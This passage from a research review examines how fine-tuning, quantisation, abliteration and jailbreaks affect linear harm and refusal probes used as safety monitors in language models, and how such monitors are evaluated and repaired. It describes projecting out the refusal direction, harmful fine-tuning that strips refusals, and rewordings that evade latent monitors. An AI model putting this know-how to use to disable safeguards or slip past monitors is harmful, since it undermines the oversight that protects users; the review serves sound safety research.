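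They also followed a related model, Olmo-3-7B, through reinforcement learning on programming problems. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.86 to 0.71, while that of probes refitted during training fell to 0.79. Reinforcement learning can therefore make an existing probe less accurate, and refitting recovered only part of the loss here. It is unknown whether RLHF would affect a harm probe in the same way, since neither the task nor the reward involved safety. Someone could repeat the experiment with harmful requests on the OLMo-2 stages and measure the effect of DPO separately from that of supervised fine-tuning. This would still not isolate the effect of classic RLHF, because OLMo-2's last stage uses checkable rewards.

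The test conditions also limit what these results mean for a working monitor. In their base-to-chat transfer tests, Llorente-Saguer and Tsatsos gave the chat models raw text so that all versions would receive identical tokens. Real users' messages are wrapped in the chat template, which a probe fitted to a base model was not trained on, and neither study tested a frozen base probe on templated prompts. The prompts were also short, single requests in English. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and Tsatsos had to compress it to 4-bit precision to run it.

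## Experiments that fix a probe and then retrain the model

Researchers isolate the effect of one kind of training by fitting a probe on a finished model, freezing the probe, fine-tuning the model on a chosen dataset, and running the same prompts again. Any change in the probe's scores then comes from that fine-tuning. Most of these experiments are small, training on a few hundred to a few thousand examples. All start from models that have already had safety training, so they test what further training does to an existing signal.

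### Fine-tuning makes probes stale, and quantisation rarely does

Duan fitted linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four properties of a prompt. The harmfulness probe was trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts with harm labels, and the refusal probe on XSTest. The privacy probe was trained to detect personal information in the text, and the high-stakes probe was trained to distinguish high-stakes from low-stakes versions of the same synthetic prompts. All four probes used the activations at the template's last token.

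Duan then updated the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it takes fewer resources to run. Three used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices, called an adapter, to add to them. One adapter was trained on general instructions, one on refusals, and one on examples of removing personal information. Three more updates merged these adapters permanently into the weights, and the last trained a refusal adapter on top of a quantised model, a method called QLoRA.

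The AUROC of frozen probes fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning and 54% after QLoRA, but in only 1.9% after quantisation. It ended below 0.70 in about one in seven fine-tuning cases and in no quantisation cases.

The benchmark's 2,520 cases overstate the amount of independent evidence, because they come from only eight separately fine-tuned models (four adapters on each of two models). Duan counts six layers and five probes per layer separately, and merging an adapter makes almost no numerical difference. In a check with three independently trained refusal adapters, the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024, so the losses did not come from one unusual training run.

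| Probe | AUROC before the update | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Cases losing at least 0.05 of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.03 | 8% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.12 | 21% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.10 | 36% |
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.07 | 57% |

These figures cover both fine-tuning and quantisation. Quantisation makes up a third of the cases for each probe but caused only 16 of the 768 large drops. For fine-tuning alone, the counts imply large drops in 50% to 54% of harmfulness cases and 8% to 12% of refusal cases.

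Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily make its monitor stale, because refusal probes held up well even when the model learned from refusals. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because XSTest's labels record whether a prompt is safe or unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. The "refusal" probe is therefore a second harm probe with different prompts. It also started close to the maximum AUROC, and across the four probes, the higher a probe's starting AUROC, the less often it suffered large drops.

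The harmfulness probe is more informative about safety training. It lost accuracy mainly after the refusal-style updates, while the privacy adapter lowered its AUROC by only 0.017. Refusal training can therefore make an existing harm monitor less accurate, at least if the monitor reads the template's last token.

### Repairing a probe without labels

Duan's refitted probes recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC, but refitting needs labelled prompts. Duan also tried a repair that needs none:

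1. Collect ordinary prompts without labels, and keep them separate from the test prompts.
2. Run each prompt through the old model and the updated one, and store the two activations from the same layer and token.
3. Fit a map $A$ that turns the updated model's activation into an estimate of the old model's activation for the same prompt.
4. For each new request, apply $A$ to the updated model's activation $x'$ and give the result to the old probe $h$, which returns the score $h(Ax')$.

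Duan does not specify how to fit the map. The simplest choice would be least squares, which picks the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert A x'_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the old and updated activations for prompt $i$. A map like this can undo a rotation. It can also stretch a weakened signal back to its old size, but it stretches the noise in the same direction too.

Of the 216 cases in the repair test, 105 had not lost enough AUROC to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Duan's criterion was lenient because a case counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, and many stale probes were already above 0.70 before realignment. But the results were much better than the criterion required. The harmfulness probe's best AUROC after realignment was 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update, and the privacy probe's was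 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855.

The repair is also evidence that the signal survived. The map is fitted without labels, so it can rebuild the old harm score only from information that the updated activations still hold. When Duan substituted a random rotation, or fitted the map to mismatched pairs of activations, the probes got worse. Duan reports the repairs in AUROC, which doesn't show how well a realigned probe works at a strict false-positive rate.

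Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested a different remedy, a probe designed to keep working after the model is retrained. The probe is fitted on the angles between each prompt's activation and the activations of a fixed set of example prompts. They fitted these probes and ordinary ones on XSTest, then trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 256 or 512 refusal examples.

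The ordinary frozen probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 of AUROC on the smaller model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger one. Angle-based probes that combined six layers lost only 0.03 to 0.04 on the smaller model and at most 0.012 on the larger one. But angle-based probes on single layers did worse than ordinary ones in most of the larger model's tests, losing up to 0.13, so much of the benefit seems to come from combining layers.

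The ordinary probes' losses are hard to reconcile with Duan's. Both studies used XSTest and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but in Duan's repair test the refusal probe's median loss was no more than 0.010 after any update. Bakker and Louizos report means, which a few badly damaged layers can pull down, while Duan reports medians. The refusal data and the strength of training may also differ. On present evidence, training on a few hundred refusal examples can lower a frozen harm probe's AUROC by anywhere from almost nothing to 0.10.

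### Benign fine-tuning changes one token and spares another

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data often weakens its refusals. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the model has stopped distinguishing harmful requests or still distinguishes them and answers anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used frozen probes to find out which.

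Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets: three of general or coding instructions, one of school mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. They used LoRA for all eight models and also fine-tuned two of them in full. Including repeated runs, this produced 138 fine-tuned models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, which they describe as weakened refusal.

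Cao and colleagues fitted separate probes at the request's last token and the template's last token before fine-tuning. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful instructions, and the harmless ones came from two ordinary instruction datasets. They measured the separation $d'$ in each fine-tuned model as a share of the separation in the original model. The table gives the median share kept, where 1 means no change.

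| Test | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal kept | Template's last token, refusal weakened | Template's last token, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen harm probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted harm probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen harm probe on XSTest | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Frozen harm probe on requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
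| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The frozen probe's AUROC at the request's last token never fell below 0.9987, even for a fine-tuned Ministral-8B that answered 92% of the harmful requests. In models with weakened refusal, activations at this token typically shifted by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but the shift left the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the probe's direction intact.

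At the template's last token, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones did not move. With the old threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal, and it never flagged a harmless one. Its AUROC was still at least 0.981, so a new threshold would catch most of the harmful requests it missed, on the same kinds of prompt.

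Refitting the linear probe raised the share of separation kept at that token from 0.38 to 0.67, so roughly half of the loss came from the frozen probe's outdated direction. The refitted probe could not recover the rest, which makes this one of the clearer cases of training weakening a harm signal at a particular place in a model.

Models that kept less of the separation tended to show a larger rise in harmful answers, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across the 138 models. Within a single model, the requests it answered had drifted further than those it still refused. On a scale where the original harmless average is 0 and the original harmful average is 1, answered requests had a median of 0.39 and refused ones 0.62. Cao and colleagues also checked some runs during training. In those that ended with weakened refusal, the separation had already halved after 25 of 200 training steps, when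 harmful answers had risen by 9 of an eventual 22 percentage points.

Some of the change is unrelated to harm. A frozen probe for whether a request was longer than average also lost accuracy at the template's last token, even where refusal stayed strong. The model computes the first word of its answer at that position, and fine-tuning trains it on that word, so many kinds of information may shift there. But the harm signal changed differently from the length signal. It shrank more than the length signal where refusal weakened, and less where refusal stayed strong.

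The near-perfect results at the request's last token depend on easy test data. When the probes had to distinguish harmful requests in two other benchmarks from ordinary requests in other collections, their AUROCs were only 0.83 to 0.96 before any fine-tuning. With their original thresholds, they flagged 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests. Probes at the template's last token flagged 97% to 99% of those requests, but also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless OR-Bench requests that sound dangerous. So the token where the signal is most stable is not necessarily the better place for a monitor.

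### What a loss of refusal can reveal about refusal training

Cao and colleagues studied the loss of refusal, while the main question here is what happens to the harm signal when training adds refusal. Their results are still relevant because, if refusal training had built the harm signal to support refusals, fine-tuning that undoes refusals should tend to undo the signal too. Fine-tuning did not undo the signal at the request's last token, but the separation at the template's last token shrank in step with refusal, as one would expect if refusal training had put much of that separation there. This fits the comparison of released models, where the strongest evidence that safety training adds a harm signal came from the final token. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* made a similar distinction between the two positions.

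*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) takes a compatible view, arguing that benign fine-tuning preserves the internal safety representation but disrupts the late-layer step that turns it into a refusal. It bases this argument on an analysis of how sharply the safety loss curves around the model's weights.

This inference is limited because fine-tuning on 1,600 harmless examples is not safety training in reverse. Refusal training could have strengthened the signal at the request's last token, and the harmless data might contain nothing that would train the model to remove it. The results also don't establish whether the drift at the template's last token causes the loss of refusal or only accompanies it. Cao and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning could have different effects.

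Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* by probing three base models, which had never learned to refuse. The probes separated harmful from benign prompts with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models built from those base models. They conclude that the separation remaining after an attack on a model's refusals comes from pretraining. Safety training seems to have improved it slightly.

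The attack in their study was fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. A hundred such examples reduced refusals from over 90% to between 0% and 6% in six chat models. Frozen probes still had AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.995, and in 67 of 72 tests they beat a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. But with their old thresholds, the probes' accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72 tests. Accuracy was lower when the scores had shifted further as a group. Resetting the threshold using only benign prompts helped in some cases, but accuracy afterwards still ranged from 45% to 97%.

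Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, ran a similar attack on three coding models, using 300 harmful examples. The attacked models gave harmful answers to 97% to 98% of requests in a set of cybersecurity tasks. Yet late-layer probes at the final prompt token still separated harmful from benign cybersecurity requests with an AUROC above 0.97, and AUROC across layers was nearly the same for the original and attacked models.

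Tian and colleagues refitted their probes on each attacked model, so their result doesn't show that an existing monitor would still have worked. It also doesn't rule out a large loss of separation. Cao and colleagues saw such a loss at the template's last token, even though AUROC stayed above 0.98.

### Why Duan and Cao report such different losses

Duan's frozen harmfulness probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC in at least half of the fine-tuning cases. None of the 138 models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned showed a drop that large on the main test set, at either token. Both studies used linear probes and mostly LoRA, so their conflicting results need an explanation.

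| | Duan | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | General instructions, refusals, removal of personal information | Five harmless datasets |
| Separately fine-tuned models | 8 | 138 |
| Token read | Template's last token | Request's last token and template's last token |
| Layers | Six, each counted separately | Median over layers in the deeper half |
| Source of harmful prompts | WildGuardMix | AdvBench and HarmBench |
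| Harm probe's AUROC before fine-tuning | 0.946 (median) | At least 0.998 |
| Main measure | Change in AUROC | Share of separation kept |

Token position may explain part of the difference, since Duan read only the token where Cao and colleagues found damage. It can't explain all of it, because their AUROC at that token stayed above 0.98.

The difficulty of the prompts explains much more. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.946 corresponds to a separation of about 2.3 standard deviations, and losing only 22% of that separation lowers AUROC by 0.05. Suppose a probe on easier prompts starts with a separation of 8. If fine-tuning leaves 38% of it, AUROC falls only from 1.00 to 0.98. The same proportional loss on Duan's harder prompts would lower AUROC from 0.946 to 0.73.

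Cao and colleagues' own harder test supports the same conclusion. On requests from other sources, even the probe at the request's last token kept only 84% of its separation where refusal had weakened, and its AUROC fell by as much as 0.07. Some of those drops would count as large in Duan's benchmark.

How serious each result is for a monitor depends partly on whether the probe's threshold was reset before measuring. Cao and colleagues' probe missed 39% of harmful requests at its old threshold, and the operator could mostly reverse that loss by setting a new threshold. Duan measures recall at a new threshold, chosen to hold the false-positive rate constant on the updated model, so the harmfulness probe's median loss of 0.10 in recall remains after recalibration.

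The fine-tuning data may explain some of the remaining difference. Duan's harm probe degraded most under refusal-style training, which acts directly on the template's last token. Cao and colleagues did not test this kind of training. Neither study froze a probe at the request's last token and then trained the model to refuse, so it is still an assumption that this token is as stable under safety training as under harmless fine-tuning.

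### Nearly unchanged activations, changed features

A developer who checks only whether the activations have moved much, instead of running these tests, could be misled. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained a small chat model, Gemma-3-1B, to refuse 2,000 harmful requests. At layer 22 of 26, the average cosine similarity between activations before and after training was 0.980, but a sparse autoencoder applied to the same activations gave a similarity of only 0.707.

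A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = g(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $g$ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. The autoencoder is trained to make $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while using few features. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and researchers can often describe the kind of text that activates it, such as legal disclaimers or computer code. Chopra used autoencoders that Google had trained on the original model, and kept them frozen. They had up to 262,144 features for activations of 1,152 numbers.

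The two similarities can differ this much because activations with a cosine of 0.980 can still differ substantially. That cosine is an angle of about 11 degrees, so for vectors of equal length, the training moved each activation by about a fifth of its length. Activations for different prompts tend to share a large common component, so a shift of that size may be as big as the differences between prompts. It can also switch many features on or off by pushing them across their thresholds.

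Other kinds of fine-tuning also have these effects. Fine-tuning the same model on mathematics problems gave a feature similarity of 0.708, and fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence implies another gave 0.557. Safety training changed the raw activations the least. The model already refused many harmful requests, so it may have had less to learn.

Chopra also argues that safety training is unusual in changing early layers more than late ones, because 30 features flipped at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method collects ten features for each direction of change it identifies, so these counts reflect only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Safety training changed layer 22 much more than layer 7 when measured by feature similarity, which was 0.898 at layer 7.

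Chopra did not fit a harm probe, so the drop to 0.707 doesn't show that a monitor would fail. A probe depends on one direction, and Cao and colleagues found that activations could move a long way without reducing the separation along that direction. Chopra's result is a more direct warning for monitors that use the autoencoder's features, since a frozen autoencoder can become outdated just as a frozen probe can.

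### Guard models that lose the distinction

The strongest apparent case of erasure comes from guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests or answers as safe or unsafe. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 harmless instructions. They measured the distance between the average final-layer activations for harmful and benign prompts, and a Fisher score, which divides that distance by the spread within the two classes. They also measured the refusal rate, which is the share of 20 harmful prompts that the model explicitly declined.

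| Guard model | Distance between classes, before and after | Fisher score, before and after | Refusal rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 2B | 12.19 → 0.00 | 0.68 → 0.00 | 85% → 0% |
| LlamaGuard-3, 8B | 12.34 → 9.97 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 5% → 15% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 11.03 → 7.94 | 0.97 → 1.01 | 35% → 5% |

Hossain and colleagues attribute the collapse of IBM's Granite Guardian to specialisation. They think a guard model concentrates the distinction between harmful and benign in a few directions, so fine-tuning can erase it more easily than in a general chat model. If so, a developer who used a guard model's activations for monitoring would actually lose that distinction, at least at that layer.

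They did not test a frozen or refitted probe on any of the models, so it is unknown whether a new probe could recover the distinction. There is good reason to expect that it could, because LlamaGuard and WildGuard both kept most of the distance between the classes. WildGuard's Fisher score rose slightly while its refusals fell, much as chat models can stop refusing without losing the harm signal.

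For Granite Guardian, a distance of exactly zero would leave a difference-of-means probe with nothing to detect at the final layer, but it may also be a sign that fine-tuning broke the whole model rather than just its representation of harm. The similarity between old and new activations also fell to 0.00, and none of the model's outputs were refusals or harmful answers. A model that produced a vector of zeros for every prompt would give the same numbers. Adding a penalty for moving activations along safety-related directions prevented the collapse and kept the refusal rate at 75%.

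The tests were also small, with activation measurements from 38 distinct harmful prompts and 20 distinct benign ones. The study identified refusals by keyword matching, which suits guard models poorly because their job is to label requests rather than decline them. Before any fine-tuning, this method classed 90% of the original LlamaGuard's outputs as ambiguous. A follow-up could refit harm probes at several layers of the collapsed Granite Guardian and also fit a probe for something unrelated, such as prompt length. This would show whether the model had lost only the harm signal or had stopped working altogether.

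## What safety training changes inside the model

Comparing probes before and after training can show that a harm signal survived a change in behaviour, but not why. To find out, researchers edit a model's activations or weights and watch how its answers change, or they trace which weights the training altered. Most of their results fit the explanation that a model first represents what a request is about, and later computation turns that representation into a reply. On this account, training on replies can lower the loss by changing the later step, without rebuilding the representation. Some results don't fit, and some of the best evidence concerns toxicity, truth and authorship rather than harmful requests.

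### Training that bypasses what it leaves in place

An early example came from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small older model that continues some prompts with abuse. Each layer of such a model has an MLP block (multilayer perceptron), made of thousands of neurons. Leaving out constant terms, the block adds this to the residual stream:

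$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The vector $k_i$ and the function $g$ determine how strongly neuron $i$ fires on the activation $x$, and $v_i$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds. Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments and searched for vectors $v_i$ that pointed in a similar direction to the probe's vector. Many of these made swear words and insults more likely, and subtracting them from the activations made the model's output less toxic.

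The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its output became much less toxic, but the toxic vectors barely changed. Small changes across other weights had shifted $x$ so that the toxic neurons fired less. When they made a handful of those neurons easier to activate, the toxic output returned.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) later showed that this account was incomplete. Lower activation of the toxic neurons explained only a minority of the drop in toxicity, and the rest came from small shifts across many other neurons. The toxic vectors survived, but training bypassed them through more diffuse changes than the first study suggested.

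A vector can survive in the weights without producing a signal in the activations, because a neuron that doesn't fire writes nothing. A monitor that reads the output of the neurons that promote toxicity would therefore detect less after DPO, which is correct because the model is producing less abuse. But DPO doesn't train the model to stop representing toxicity in the user's own text.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared supervised safety training, DPO and unlearning on artificial tasks where they controlled which instructions counted as unsafe, and checked the results on Llama chat models. All three methods made small changes to the MLP weights that mainly affected unsafe inputs, moving them towards the weights' null space (the directions that a matrix maps to zero). The models processed safe inputs much as before, so the activations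 split into a safe cluster and an unsafe one.

By this account, safety training should help a harm probe, since a linear classifier needs two separate clusters. But Jain, Lubana and colleagues also found that jailbreak prompts produced activations closer to the safe cluster, and the model processed them as if they were safe. A monitor reading the same activations would then miss the prompts it was most needed for. Later work found that whether the monitor misses them depends on which token it reads.

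### The refusal direction and abliteration

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran the experiments behind abliteration, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they averaged the activations for harmful and for harmless instructions at the template tokens after the request. The difference between the averages gave a candidate direction for each layer and token, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best. With $\hat r$ as that direction scaled to length 1, they removed it from every activation:

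$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

When the direction $\hat r$ was projected out of their activations, the models answered most harmful requests. Adding the direction at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. People make abliterated models by building the same projection permanently into the weights, so that no layer can add anything along $\hat r$.

A short calculation shows why a harm signal can survive the edit. Suppose the harmful and harmless averages differ by a vector $\Delta$, at an angle $\varphi$ to the refusal direction. Projecting out $\hat r$ leaves a gap of

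$$\lVert \Delta' \rVert = \lVert \Delta \rVert \sin\varphi$$

Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-2. At that angle, deleting the refusal direction would leave 99.5% of the gap between harmful and harmless requests. At the template's last token, the two directions nearly coincide, so little of the gap would remain. This calculation ignores the deletion's effect on later layers, but it agrees with Llorente-Saguer's finding that deleting the refusal direction badly damaged refitted probes at that token and hardly affected probes that pooled over the request.

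Later studies qualified the idea that refusal is a single direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that describes refusal as a cone containing several independent directions. In that description, the difference of averages approximates the cone's axis.

The base model's refusal direction had little effect in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, and it also transferred poorly when Du and colleagues tested a small Qwen1.5 model and Gemma-2-9B. Transfer from the chat model to the base model works better. Earlier work that they cite showed that base models already refuse some harmful instructions, and that a chat model's refusal direction can control refusal in its base model. A base model therefore seems to contain machinery that responds to the chat model's refusal direction, even though prompting the base model doesn't produce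 a matching direction.

### The refusal mechanism depends on the training method

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used three methods to train three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, to refuse unsafe requests. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second was supervised fine-tuning on answers that reasoned about whether the request was safe before giving the decision. The third was ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation), which resembles DPO but doesn't need a reference copy of the model.

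In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were the most similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8 in the later layers of Gemma. Training on written reasoning produced the most distinct direction. In Llama and Qwen, the strength of the refusal direction peaked sharply in the later-middle layers after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training on reasoning.

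Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find which components produced refusals. This method copies activations from one run of a model into another and measures how much the answer changes. One run used a harmful prompt and the other a harmless one. In Llama, a single attention head at layer 30 had the largest effect after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it suppressed refusal. After training on reasoning, the MLP block at layer 31 had the largest effect, and it promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, all the components tested had roughly equal effects after either supervised fine-tuning or ORPO.

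The comparison was less controlled than intended. The two supervised methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while ORPO, which needed paired answers, used 11,179 prompts matched to a safety dataset. Differences between ORPO and the others may therefore come partly from the data. The result for written reasoning may be distinct because a model trained to reason first doesn't have to commit to a refusal at the start of its answer, so a direction taken from the prompt may contain less information about the decision.

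Nguyen and colleagues didn't fit harm probes, so their results don't show whether the three methods also leave different harm signals. A developer who switches from supervised refusals to preference training, or adds reasoning, will probably need to refit a refusal probe. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations during training, might change still more.

### Harmfulness and refusal have different effects

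Zhao and colleagues first found that removing the template tokens after the user's request made chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests. The models had still read the entire request, so the refusal seemed to form at those few tokens.

Zhao and colleagues compared the request's last token, which tracks harmfulness, with the template's last token, which tracks whether the model will refuse. They sorted each request by whether its activation was closer to the centre of the activations for harmful requests that the model refused or for harmless requests that it accepted. They also tried neighbouring token positions, but only the request's last token grouped requests by harmfulness.

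Clusters alone don't show that the model treats harmfulness and refusal differently, so the researchers also steered the model along each direction. Adding either the harmfulness or the refusal direction to a harmless request made Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models refuse it. This result doesn't distinguish the two directions, because steering could make a model treat the request as harmful or push it directly into refusing.

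Their reply inversion task separates these cases. They appended a question to the request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". The model therefore had to use an agreeable word to call a request harmful, and a word that resembles a refusal to call it harmless. The table shows the pattern they report.

| Request | Answer without steering | After steering on harmfulness | After adding the refusal direction |
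|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (harmfulness added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (harmfulness subtracted) | No |

The second row is more informative, because adding the refusal direction to a harmful request produced "No", meaning the request is harmless. If the direction represented harm, it should have made "Certainly" even more likely. The direction seems to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever those words mean in context.

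A reader of their post objected that answering "No" is not a refusal to answer, so the result might undermine the idea that this direction controls refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is a functional name, and that the direction mostly carries a shallow signal for producing refusal words. They added that steering gave mixed results without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", and that the model sometimes ignored the question and declined. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the two directions differ than it is of exactly what either one represents.

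They also found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. A monitor trained on one kind of harm may therefore miss another, even when the model refuses both in the same way.

### Robust to retraining, fragile to rewording

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness signal survives training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The training reversed the models' refusals but barely changed the signal. This result is consistent with later fine-tuning experiments by Lee, Lee and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues.

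Jailbreaks change the prompt instead of the model. Because some of them weaken the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, Zhao and colleagues built a monitor, Latent Guard, on the harmfulness signal. At each layer $\ell$ it compares the activation $h_\ell$ with the harmful centre $\mu^+_\ell$ and the harmless centre $\mu^-_\ell$, and averages the differences over all layers:

$$s(x) = \operatorname{mean}_\ell\,\big[\cos(h_\ell, \mu^+_\ell) - \cos(h_\ell, \mu^-_\ell)\big]$$

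Latent Guard flags a request when $s$ is zero or more. It was right on 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model's internal signal could itself serve as a safeguard.

That conclusion is less well supported than the difference between the two tokens. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) repeated the analysis on 15 chat models from four developers. It used the prompts on which models disagree to test whether a monitor's score follows the request or the particular model's decision.

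Take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts that exactly one of them refuses. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's score picks out A's refusals, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. The statistic is

$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both scores depended only on the prompt and ranked prompts identically, any ordering that helped identify A's refusals would make B's harder to identify by the same amount, and $\Pi$ would be 0. A positive value means each score tracks its own model's refusals. Using the probability that a model's reply begins with a refusing word as the score gives a $\Pi$ of about 0.45 on the same prompts.

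The table shows their results for Latent Guard. The last two rows come from 2,248 existing requests, reworded so that harmful ones look innocent or harmless ones look alarming.

| Median result for Latent Guard | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Π, from disagreements between models | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| AUROC for harm, reworded requests | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Harmful reworded requests caught, at the same false-alarm rate as the model's refusals | 23% | 44% |

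So the request's last token carries little information about the model's own decision, as Zhao and colleagues said. But it is also a weak signal of harm when requests are reworded. The models refused 32% of the harmful reworded requests, more than Latent Guard caught using that token. A classifier based only on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.75 and beat Latent Guard in every model. Llama Guard 3 also beat Latent Guard in every model, including on persuasive prompts, which reverses the earlier comparison.

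Part of the reversal comes from how the two studies measured performance. A monitor with a low threshold catches more jailbreaks because it flags more of everything. Mishra and colleagues held the false-alarm rate fixed and also wrapped harmless requests in the same jailbreak styles. On those matched sets, they added the share of harmful prompts that Latent Guard missed to the share of harmless ones it flagged. The total was between 0.78 and 0.96, where lower is better and random guessing gives 1. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.50.

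A better probe improves the results somewhat. With 2,000 labelled examples per class, a linear probe at the request's last token reached an AUROC of 0.81, about the same as a classifier that used sentence embeddings from a separate, much smaller model. The probe's one clear advantage was on harmful requests framed persuasively, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher than the classifier's. It did better on these requests in all 15 models.

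The better results at the template's last token are also less useful than they look. Latent Guard performed no better at that token than a refusal direction built in the style of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues. Much of its gain came from replies that keyword matching had counted as answers. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial, sanitised or unusually worded refusals, so the monitor was partly detecting refusals that the keyword list had missed.

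Jailbreaks may also lower the harmfulness signal. *HARC* reports that successful jailbreaks suppress both directions before the model begins its answer, and Mishra and colleagues cite a similar finding by Ball and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues claimed only that some jailbreaks leave harmfulness intact, so these findings don't contradict theirs, but they bring back part of the problem that Jain, Lubana and colleagues described. The harm signal at the request's last token seems to hold up better when the model is changed than when the prompt is changed.

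### When post-training changes how a model reads its own activations

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested more directly whether post-training changes a representation or how later computation uses it. The study covered six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI and whether English statements were true; neither task involved harmful requests.

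Laubrock scored the models' answers on the same scale as the probes. The raw score was the log probability of one answer minus that of the other, which ranks the texts even if the model always gives the same answer. Reversing the earlier formula converts the AUROC of that ranking to a separation, $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$. A negative value means the model ranks the texts the wrong way round.

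Post-training made the models worse at telling human from AI texts. Probes separated the two well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper segments and 3.70 on textbook summaries, but the models' own answers mostly had a $d'$ near zero or below. On identical prompts, post-training lowered the answers' $d'$ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage, the answers lost most of their $d'$ on the textbook summaries during supervised fine-tuning.

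Three methods then located the change, and each answers a different question.

| Method | What it does | Main result for authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Probe transfer | Fits a probe on one version and tests it on the other | Little loss at the tokens of the text, large loss at the prompt's last token |
| Model stitching | Joins the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other | Weights in the early layers carry the change |
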